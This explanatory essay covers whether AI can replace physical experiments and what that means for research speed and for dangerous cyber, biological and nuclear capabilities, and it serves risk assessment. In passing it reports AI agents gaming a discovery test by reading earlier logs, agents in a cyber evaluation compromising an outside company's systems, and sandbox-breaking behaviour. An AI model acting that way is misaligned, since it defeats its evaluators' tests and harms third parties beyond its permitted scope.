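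Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used simulated worlds with altered laws to test agents rather than train them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five worlds that imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each has about five rules that would be false on Earth, so remembering textbook science can mislead an agent. For up to 24 hours, the agent repeatedly proposes explanations, chooses experiments and reads the results from virtual instruments.

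GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world of causes and effects, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring was generous, because it counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalize false rules. Even so, the results show that current models can sometimes discover laws that contradict what they learned in training, as long as they can run experiments.

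When old logs were visible, some of ARIA's agents also tried to take a shortcut by reading what earlier attempts had found instead of running their own experiments. This would be sensible in ordinary research, but it spoiled a test of whether agents could make discoveries themselves, so Rowstron and Chadha closed off the logs. If such a shortcut worked during training, reinforcement learwould reward it, and the agent would start work in a real laboratory having practised looking up answers rather than experimenting.

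In a separate task, agents had to design a material from 40 ingredients using noisy measurements. Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average when it could write its own code, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Extra experiments are cheap to run in a simulator, but a laboratory would have to pay and wait for each one. Rowstron and Chadha say their simulated worlds are not real wet labs, and they did not test whether success in the simulations predicts success in a real lab.

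Another system, *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), is designed to keep the number of experiments small. Language models propose several explanations, and the system runs the experiment for which those explanations predict the most different results. The result rules some of them out, and the process repeats. Once one explanation looks stable, the system switches to experiments that measure it more precisely.

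Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, show why the choice matters. Suppose one explanation says that a reaction levels off as its starting material becomes more concentrated, and another says that too much of the material slows the reaction down. With *S* as the concentration, two possible formulas for the speed are

100*S* ÷ (1 + *S*) and 100*S* ÷ (1 + *S* + *S*²/100).

At a concentration of 1, they predict speeds of 50 and 49.75, which a real instrument might not distinguish. At a concentration of 100, they predict about 99 and 50, so one rough measurement is enough to choose between them.

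The system needed two to five times fewer experiments than the strongest competing methods. It recovered the exact law in 67.6% of tasks on a physics test and 35.1% on an enzyme test, and the exact network of influences in 31.1% of tasks on a gene test. The language models received no extra training. All three tests were simulated, and the experiments the team describes return answers without noise. Without noise, 50 and 49.75 can be told apart immediately, so the method's advantage could be larger or smaller with real instruments. The team reports no test in a physical laboratory.

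A biology model called rbio1 comes closer to training on simulated science. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a biological simulator's predictions instead of new measurements. This makes rewards easy to produce, but the model can also learn the simulator's bias. That is a serious risk with genetic changes, since several large models that predict their effects have failed to beat simple formulas. The developers tested rbio1 on stored results of real genetic experiments. This is a better test than another simulation, but it measures how well the model predicts results, not whether it can run a laboratory.

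The missing experiment is a laboratory version of PhantomEnvironments. Researchers could train one agent in hundreds of invented chemistries, give an otherwise identical agent no such training, and let both test the same number of real battery cells. If the trained agent found better additives, that would be good evidence that simulated practice can teach an AI to experiment. Both agents would still have learned which additives work by testing the real cells.

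## How much faster research becomes when some experiments are skipped

Avoiding experiments speeds up research only to the extent that people were waiting for the results. Suppose experiments take a share *s* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *a* times faster. AI also avoids a share *k* of the experiment time and runs the remaining experiments *b* times faster. Then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − *s*)/*a* + *s*(1 − *k*)/*b*.

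Take a project that spends 60% of its time on experiments, so *s* is 0.6. AI does everything else 100 times faster but can't speed up any single experiment, so *a* is 100 and *b* is 1:

| Experiment time avoided | New time ÷ old time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 0.304 | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 0.064 | 16 times |
| All | 0.004 | 250 times |

Once AI does the non-experimental work this quickly, speeding it up further barely helps. Even if AI did that work 1,000 times faster, avoiding half of the experiment time would still make the project only 3.3 times faster. Without that further increase, avoiding 95% of the experiment time instead of 90% would raise the project's speed-up from 16 times to 29 times. People who agree that AI can replace most experiments may therefore still expect very different speed-ups.

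The share *s* also varies by field. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that in pure mathematics a computer can hold the problem, the proposed solutions and the decisive checks, so *s* is close to zero. A battery project that spends 95% of its time on life tests would become 5% faster if AI avoided none of those tests, and about twice as fast if AI avoided half.

### Order, mistakes and confirmation

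*k* can look larger than it is when experiments run side by side. As with the battery maker's life tests, skipping some experiments speeds up the project only if a whole round of tests disappears or gets shorter. Amodei's minimum number of rounds would limit how large *k* can be.

The formula also assumes that the project reaches the same result as before. An AI that decides which experiments to skip will sometimes discard an idea that would have worked. If its choices deliver 70% of the gain from the best ideas, the figure the square-root rule gave for Claude Opus 5.5, then a project that runs 3.3 times as fast makes only about 2.3 times as much progress in the same time.

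AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes this kind of mistake. Researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. Expert reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The formula would still count all the time that the abandoned directions would have taken as time saved.

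Human researchers also waste a lot of time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An AI that recognized even half of those ideas in advance could skip many experiments without losing any progress.

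Final confirmation adds a fixed delay. Suppose it takes 10% of the original project, leaving 50% for experiments that AI might avoid. Avoiding 90% of those experiments would make the project 6.5 times faster, rather than 16 times. Even if AI avoided every experiment except the confirmation, the project would be less than ten times faster.

### Testing who chooses better experiments

To use the formula, forecasters need an estimate of how much experiment time a good researcher can save. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this for small AI research projects. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark covers the last two.

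It has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or predicting which answers people prefer. A researcher, either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, and the researcher designs the next experiment. Because Claude writes the code for every researcher, their own programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison much. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

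Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They calculated each model's compute multiplier by dividing the experimental computing the expert used by the amount the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours of computing and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model takes 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

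Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.30. Its 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 1.60, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The leading models' multipliers doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and have doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's multiplier, although the period of faster growth covers less than a year.

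The tests ran one at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 cuts waiting time on the same chip by 57%. In the example project, that would give a speed-up of about 3.8, with a range of 1.9 to 7.1 across the interval.

The models didn't get much further than the experts, though. With the full 40 hours, Claude Opus 5.5's final scores were about 1.14 times as good as the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. By this measure, models have improved steadily since 2023, with scores doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions and found that every component already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

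### Quick feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks may overstate the models' abilities. They designed the tasks to be easy to check, with scores that are fairly free of noise and usually take less than ten minutes to calculate. Developers of leading models use far more computing power and often lack such a clear measure of progress.

In a harder version of four tasks, the models had no access to the scoring program or to their scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores.

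Cost may bias the results in the other direction. An average run cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so the model might do better with an equal budget. But METR (2026) found that AI agents generally beat human researchers on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, however, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead throughout.

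### Choosing experiments and predicting their results

A researcher can save computing power by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it, or by running a more informative experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. The models read a description of each experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicted the experiment's score.

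The researchers divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Guessing that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.608. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Today's models have closed about half of the gap between these figures. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

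Prediction is therefore improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier. The recent gains probably come mainly from choosing and interpreting experiments better, which supports the weak claim that research needs fewer experiments. A model whose predictions are only halfway to the best possible still has to run most of the experiments that matter.

Thinking more between experiments may help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do this, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It needed about 1.4 times less computing than before, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

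### When faster research produces better researchers

AI research differs from battery research because the models it produces can do the next round of research. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models may choose better experiments, which would speed up the search for better algorithms. Forecasters want to know whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or people.

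The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a well-known model of the loop. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the takeoff period in this model starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The length of this period depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters had to estimate that rate by judgment, so Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the estimate with their measurement.

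They compared the multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, had assumed about 8 points per doubling. Substituting 4.6 had these effects:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's figure |
|---|---|---|
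| Better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence arrives before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, that taste improves as fast in a large laboratory as on one chip, and that skill at picking problems, which they didn't measure, improves equally fast. The interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so their data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original figure.

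### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) doubt that the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself yet. They ask what would happen if a developer's staff and computing power stopped growing, so that any further acceleration had to come from AI itself.

Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has grown at the same rate. To keep up this pace, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. Better models can therefore sustain this pace by speeding up research only if a 4.5-point gain doubles the amount of useful research, an increase of about 15% per point.

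Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's models then gained about 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by roughly 50% instead of 100%. If nothing else grew, each doubling would take longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But they also think each point is becoming more valuable, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose".

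Other estimates of the shortfall vary widely. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

TasteVal could narrow the gap, because Cunningham and colleagues' model omits the experimental computing that better taste saves. A gain of 4.6 points on the benchmark doubles the value of each hour of computing, which is almost exactly the rate the loop needs. But this helps only with the part of the budget spent on experiments. The rest of the loop depends on how much AI researchers improve with each point, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 15% to 30%.

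Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI did all the research, the loop would sustain itself when that figure is above about 21%. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Their share may well be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, though this excludes salaries and may have fallen since. The benchmark therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration more plausible in a fully automated laboratory, but gives much less reason to expect it while people still do a large part of the work.

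Extrapolating from early gains is also risky. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the high ones for people. The first robots bring in a lot of fruit quickly, but the harvest slows unless later robots can reach higher. TasteVal's lack of original solutions is consistent with this model.

### Is computing for experiments the limit?

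In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers imagined having abundant AI labor, and most said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

Data from AI companies haven't settled whether labor can replace computing in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied spending at four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing equally, labor seemed able to replace it. But when they accounted for the growing size of leading models, and so of the experiments needed to improve them, research seemed to require both.

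A small difference in how easily labor can replace computing has a large effect on how much faster research can become. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither can replace the other and rises as replacement gets easier. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to an argument by the research group Epoch AI that uses an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American factories. If AI research had the same elasticity, and labor and computing started out equally important, unlimited labor would make research five or six times faster. With an elasticity of 0.83, the limit would be about 30 times.

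The value of a compute multiplier also depends on whether it saves waiting time or hardware. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a multiplier of 2.3 would speed up research by about 1.5 times if it is worth no more than 2.3 times as many chips. TasteVal measured waiting time saved, which should be worth more because researchers who get results sooner can use them to plan the next test.

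The newest evidence is a METR report published on November 5, 2026, based on about 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although that figure is very uncertain.

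METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. The doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because people still direct the research and Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires progress to accelerate even if staff and computing don't grow.

Experiments could still be slowing progress without stopping it. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. But if they were right, and experiments took half of the company's research time and none were skipped, the formula would give a speed-up of about 1.8, close to the measured 1.9. Exaggerated answers in the polls would explain the difference between 12 and 1.9 just as well.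 To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how long Anthropic's researchers spend waiting for results, and before the report came out the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

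## What this means for dangerous capabilities

An AI company that waits for results loses time and money, but it can at least experiment openly. Someone developing a weapon may need materials that governments control, and has to hide every test. How fast AI could bring a dangerous capability within reach therefore depends on how many physical trials the capability requires, which varies greatly between fields:

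| Field | What a trial involves | Usual wait for a result | What limits the number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Attacking a copy of the software | Seconds to hours | Computing, and the risk of detection on live systems |
| AI research | Training and testing a model | Minutes to months | Chips |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Making and testing physical material | Days to months | Skill, supplies, equipment and secrecy |
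| Nuclear weapons | Setting off an explosion | Years, with preparation | Nuclear material and the risk of detection |

### Cyber attack and AI research

A cyber attack is software acting on other software, so attackers can practise on a copy of their target. A web browser on the attacker's computer behaves as it does on the victim's, given the same version and settings, whereas a simulated battery always differs somewhat from a physical one. A failed attempt on the copy may take only seconds, and nobody else finds out about it.

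A whole organization is harder to copy, because it has many machines with their own settings and people who may notice an intruder. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to take them over. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

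These targets were easy because they had no defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. AISI had spent five months building the network, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a model solved it "the first time we used it".

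The models cracked AISI's hardened cyber range by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A battery laboratory couldn't finish even one life test in that time. Whether AI can replace experiments therefore matters little for cyber attacks, because experiments on software are quick and cheap enough to run.

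Zero Energy still lacked much of what protects a real company. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff, no automated response to an attack and no real users. AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons and disabled the models' own safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or evade a capable security team. Defenders make it risky to experiment on a live network, since a failed attempt may expose the attacker. Rehearsing on a copy avoids this risk, but the attacker still has to find out how a particular company has arranged its network, much as Lee's imagined invader of Taiwan has to find out where the troops are.

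AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and OpenAI has evidence from real products. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's highest cyber risk rating, Critical, which no earlier model had received. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

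Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known security flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are good evidence for the first condition, although OpenAI was judging its own model. The company also acknowledges that, in an earlier incident, agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems, which shows that skills that work in a test environment can also work outside it.

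AI research is also done on computers, but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The danger is that AI systems might improve one another faster than people can check them. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. If a later model came close, computing power would limit its progress far more than physical trials would. Large data centers are also easier for governments to find and count than people with laptops.

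Rapid progress in AI research wouldn't bring equally rapid progress in biology, because a better model might choose better experiments, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

### Novices in a laboratory

A biological or chemical weapon is a physical thing that someone has to make. Language models do well on written tests about laboratory work, but this doesn't show that they can help an untrained person do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest experiment of its kind. (This is a different Hong from the battery researcher.)

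The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The five tasks modeled work with viruses, and three of them formed a core sequence.

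Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

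The AI group did somewhat better on partial progress. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

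The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, so even the nine people who finished didn't show they could complete a real project alone.

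### Can people learn hands-on skill from text?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as recognizing when cells look unhealthy. If dangerous work depends on it, a model trained on every written record still can't teach a person what they need. Others argue that much of this skill is ordinary technique that a patient enough tutor could explain.

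The trial gives some support to both sides. Participants with and without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique helps more than reading about it. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

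More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor. The models were least useful in a task that depended on choosing the right materials, where they often gave wrong answers. This was a problem of written knowledge rather than manual skill, so better models might correct it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Video, or a system that watches through a camera and comments, could help with manual skill.

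Trained scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Trained scientists already have practical skills, so an AI could help them most by choosing what to try next. But War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that a better design still requires supplies and production.

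Laboratory robots already replace some human skill in assembling battery cells, and they could eventually do the same in other laboratory work. The barrier would then be access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check what customers want to make.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers existing weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. In its July 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, it had judged the same of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

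The two thresholds also differ in how much they depend on experiments. Someone copying an existing weapon mainly has to reproduce work that others have already tested. A new weapon goes beyond existing records, so its makers would need either new tests or unusually good predictions. The weak results on predicting genetic changes suggest that current models couldn't reliably supply such predictions, although those results came from different and often more specialized systems.

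Anthropic revised the second threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the updates to its safety policy.

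Under the new wording, a model might fall short of the threshold and still bring a new weapon much closer. Suppose it can't replace a specialist but lets a team of specialists reach its goal with three rounds of tests instead of ten. By Amodei's reasoning, that could save most of the time the team would otherwise need.

It is also hard to measure whether a model can replace a leading expert. Outside reviewers agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, probably didn't reach CB-2, but objected that this judgment relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone independent to check the judgment.

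Safeguards make the judgment somewhat less critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of that model, and the one for general use has extra protections against risky biology tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the version for general use that Anthropic released in November still blocks most biology research, but organizations can apply for fuller access. These safeguards prevent misuse only while the filters work and nobody steals the model or releases a similar one without filters.

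### A bomb designed without a test

Nuclear weapons provide the clearest historical evidence on how far people can get without experiments. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two young physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next.

The National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project, reports that they took about three years. Their plans were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

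The physicists called their final design "credible without a test", but they didn't rely on reasoning alone. They knew that a bomb could work, they had two decades of published research on relevant physics and engineering, and they could get outside help with computations and experiments. Their design is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the strong claim that some technologies need no new experiments.

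The laboratory let the physicists communicate only in writing with the committee that monitored them, because a surprised look might have revealed whether an idea was promising. In April 1967, their design went through a "hypothetical test", with no explosion. They didn't learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore.

These rules prevented accidental hints, but written answers can also contain useful information. When experts at a weapons laboratory predict the result of a test, they draw on what they have learned from real tests. People with that experience also gave the final verdict. A country without such experts could have produced the same plans, but would have had less reason to trust them.

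The physicists saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is more complex, without testing, so their success applied to a type of weapon that others had already built and tested. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs in ability. They designed a weapon without making any of the material for it. The project's estimates included large plants and several hundred staff, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the main barrier even today.

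### Maintaining weapons by simulation

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. For more than three decades afterward, its laboratories relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether aging weapons would still work. This might make it seem that a good enough simulator could replace trials almost anywhere.

The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, by its official count, before it stopped testing. Scientists could compare their simulations with measurements from those explosions. They also kept taking weapons apart to inspect them and running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Simulation replaced only the nuclear explosive tests, and only for weapons similar to ones that had already passed them.

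The same simulator would be less trustworthy for a very different weapon, and a country without test records couldn't check its own simulator nearly as well. The case is strong evidence for the middle claim, that old results plus a few well-chosen checks can be enough, but only in a field where the tests have already been done. Such records are also worth protecting, because a copy could save another country some of the tests that the United States needed.

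### Dangers in what people already know

The physicist Michael Nielsen, co-author of a standard textbook on quantum computing, worries more generally that existing science may contain dangerous possibilities nobody has noticed, and that a very capable AI might find them. He is particularly concerned about cheap and simple ways to cause enormous harm without the factories that a nuclear weapon requires.

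Nielsen accepts that reasoning can't settle everything, because so much depends on facts that someone has to observe. But where people have an extremely accurate theory, that theory already incorporates those facts. An AI could then explore the theory's consequences without a laboratory, as Einstein worked out that gravity slows clocks long before anyone could measure the effect.

CRISPR and Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis show that useful ideas can lie unnoticed in the literature for years, and harmful ones presumably can too.

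However, a possibility that follows from known laws may still be too hard to calculate, as the difficulty of simulating a whole battery shows. Theories in biology are also much less exact than those in physics. Nielsen's argument is strongest where the theory is accurate, the calculation is manageable and the result is easy to build. Software comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and AI models are already finding software flaws that human experts missed.

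Another reply is that we have no reason to expect an AI to limit itself to existing data. Like Amodei's virtual biologist, it could have robots run the few most informative experiments. This makes the concern more serious in one way, since the AI wouldn't have to get everything right by reasoning alone. But it would also need laboratories and supplies and face delays, which would give people a chance to notice.

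Nobody can say how many such dangers exist, because they would be possibilities that people have overlooked. A long search that found nothing would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that a more capable system would also find nothing.

### Can attackers do without reliability?

Untested predictions could be far more useful for doing harm than for making products, because an attacker might be satisfied with one success in ten, while a battery maker needs a product that works almost every time.

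Under the rule for skipping a test, (1 − *p*) × *L* < *T*, an attacker may be able to act on a less reliable prediction than a battery maker could. *L*, the loss from a mistake, may be lower because an attacker has no customers to compensate. *T*, the burden of a test, may be higher because a test could lead to arrest. If *L* is only twice *T*, a prediction that is more than 50% reliable is enough to skip the test.

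This argument is most convincing for cyber attacks, where attempts take few resources. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April. A model with that success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since defenders who notice the first attempt can prepare for the second.

With a physical weapon, the attacker has fewer chances to find out what went wrong. Suppose a project has six steps, and an untested prediction is right 70% of the time at each step. All six predictions are right about 12% of the time. If the group can test each step and try once more after a failure, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole project succeeds about 57% of the time. This assumes the second try is as likely to work as the first. If the first failed because of a mistaken belief that the group hasn't corrected,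 the second will probably fail too.

In the trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, participants could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and about 94% still didn't finish. A group working in secret would usually have less equipment and fewer chances to try. This is a good reason to doubt that tolerance for failure alone makes such weapons easy to build.

In the same example, if better predictions raised the reliability of each untested step from 70% to 90%, the chance of success would rise to 53%, almost as high as if every step were tested and retried. An AI that made people somewhat better at every stage could therefore matter a great deal, even if no single improvement looked alarming.

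The need for testing also depends on what the attacker wants. A government that hopes to deter its neighbors has more reason to test a weapon, because both sides must believe it will work. A small group that wants to cause destruction may accept a much lower chance of success, but it usually has less money and skill.

### What evaluations should measure

For software, evaluators can test the dangerous capability almost directly. Adding active defenders would be the most useful improvement, since their absence is the main reason to doubt that AISI's results apply to well-protected companies. AISI said in April that it planned networks with monitoring and real-time response. Mathur reports that AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have models start from both outside and inside the network. This would show whether they still succeed without starting with access.

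In biology, the evaluations themselves are slow experiments. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced most of the ones it tested. Developers can't repeat such a trial for every release, but they could run quick tests on every model and an occasional hands-on trial to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. Yang and colleagues similarly used a few real results to correct a simulator's scores.

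Evaluators should also use harmless tasks to count how many attempts a model saves. Measuring only whether people eventually succeed is cruder, and it missed much of the progress the novices made. Some trials should include trained scientists, since they may gain more from advice about what to test. Evaluators should check whether a model can identify which of its predictions are reliable, because that could help users decide which tests to skip.

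Safety filters stopped some of the best models from attempting many of the biology tasks in Tu and colleagues' benchmark, so scores from the public versions can understate what an unfiltered model could do. Evaluators need access to versions without the filters, as AISI had for its cyber tests.

Publishing detailed results could show attackers which models and methods are most useful. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing overall findings and sharing the details only with developers and governments. But outsiders then have to trust a company's judgment, which may rest on the opinions of a handful of experts.

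### Restricting sensitive biological data

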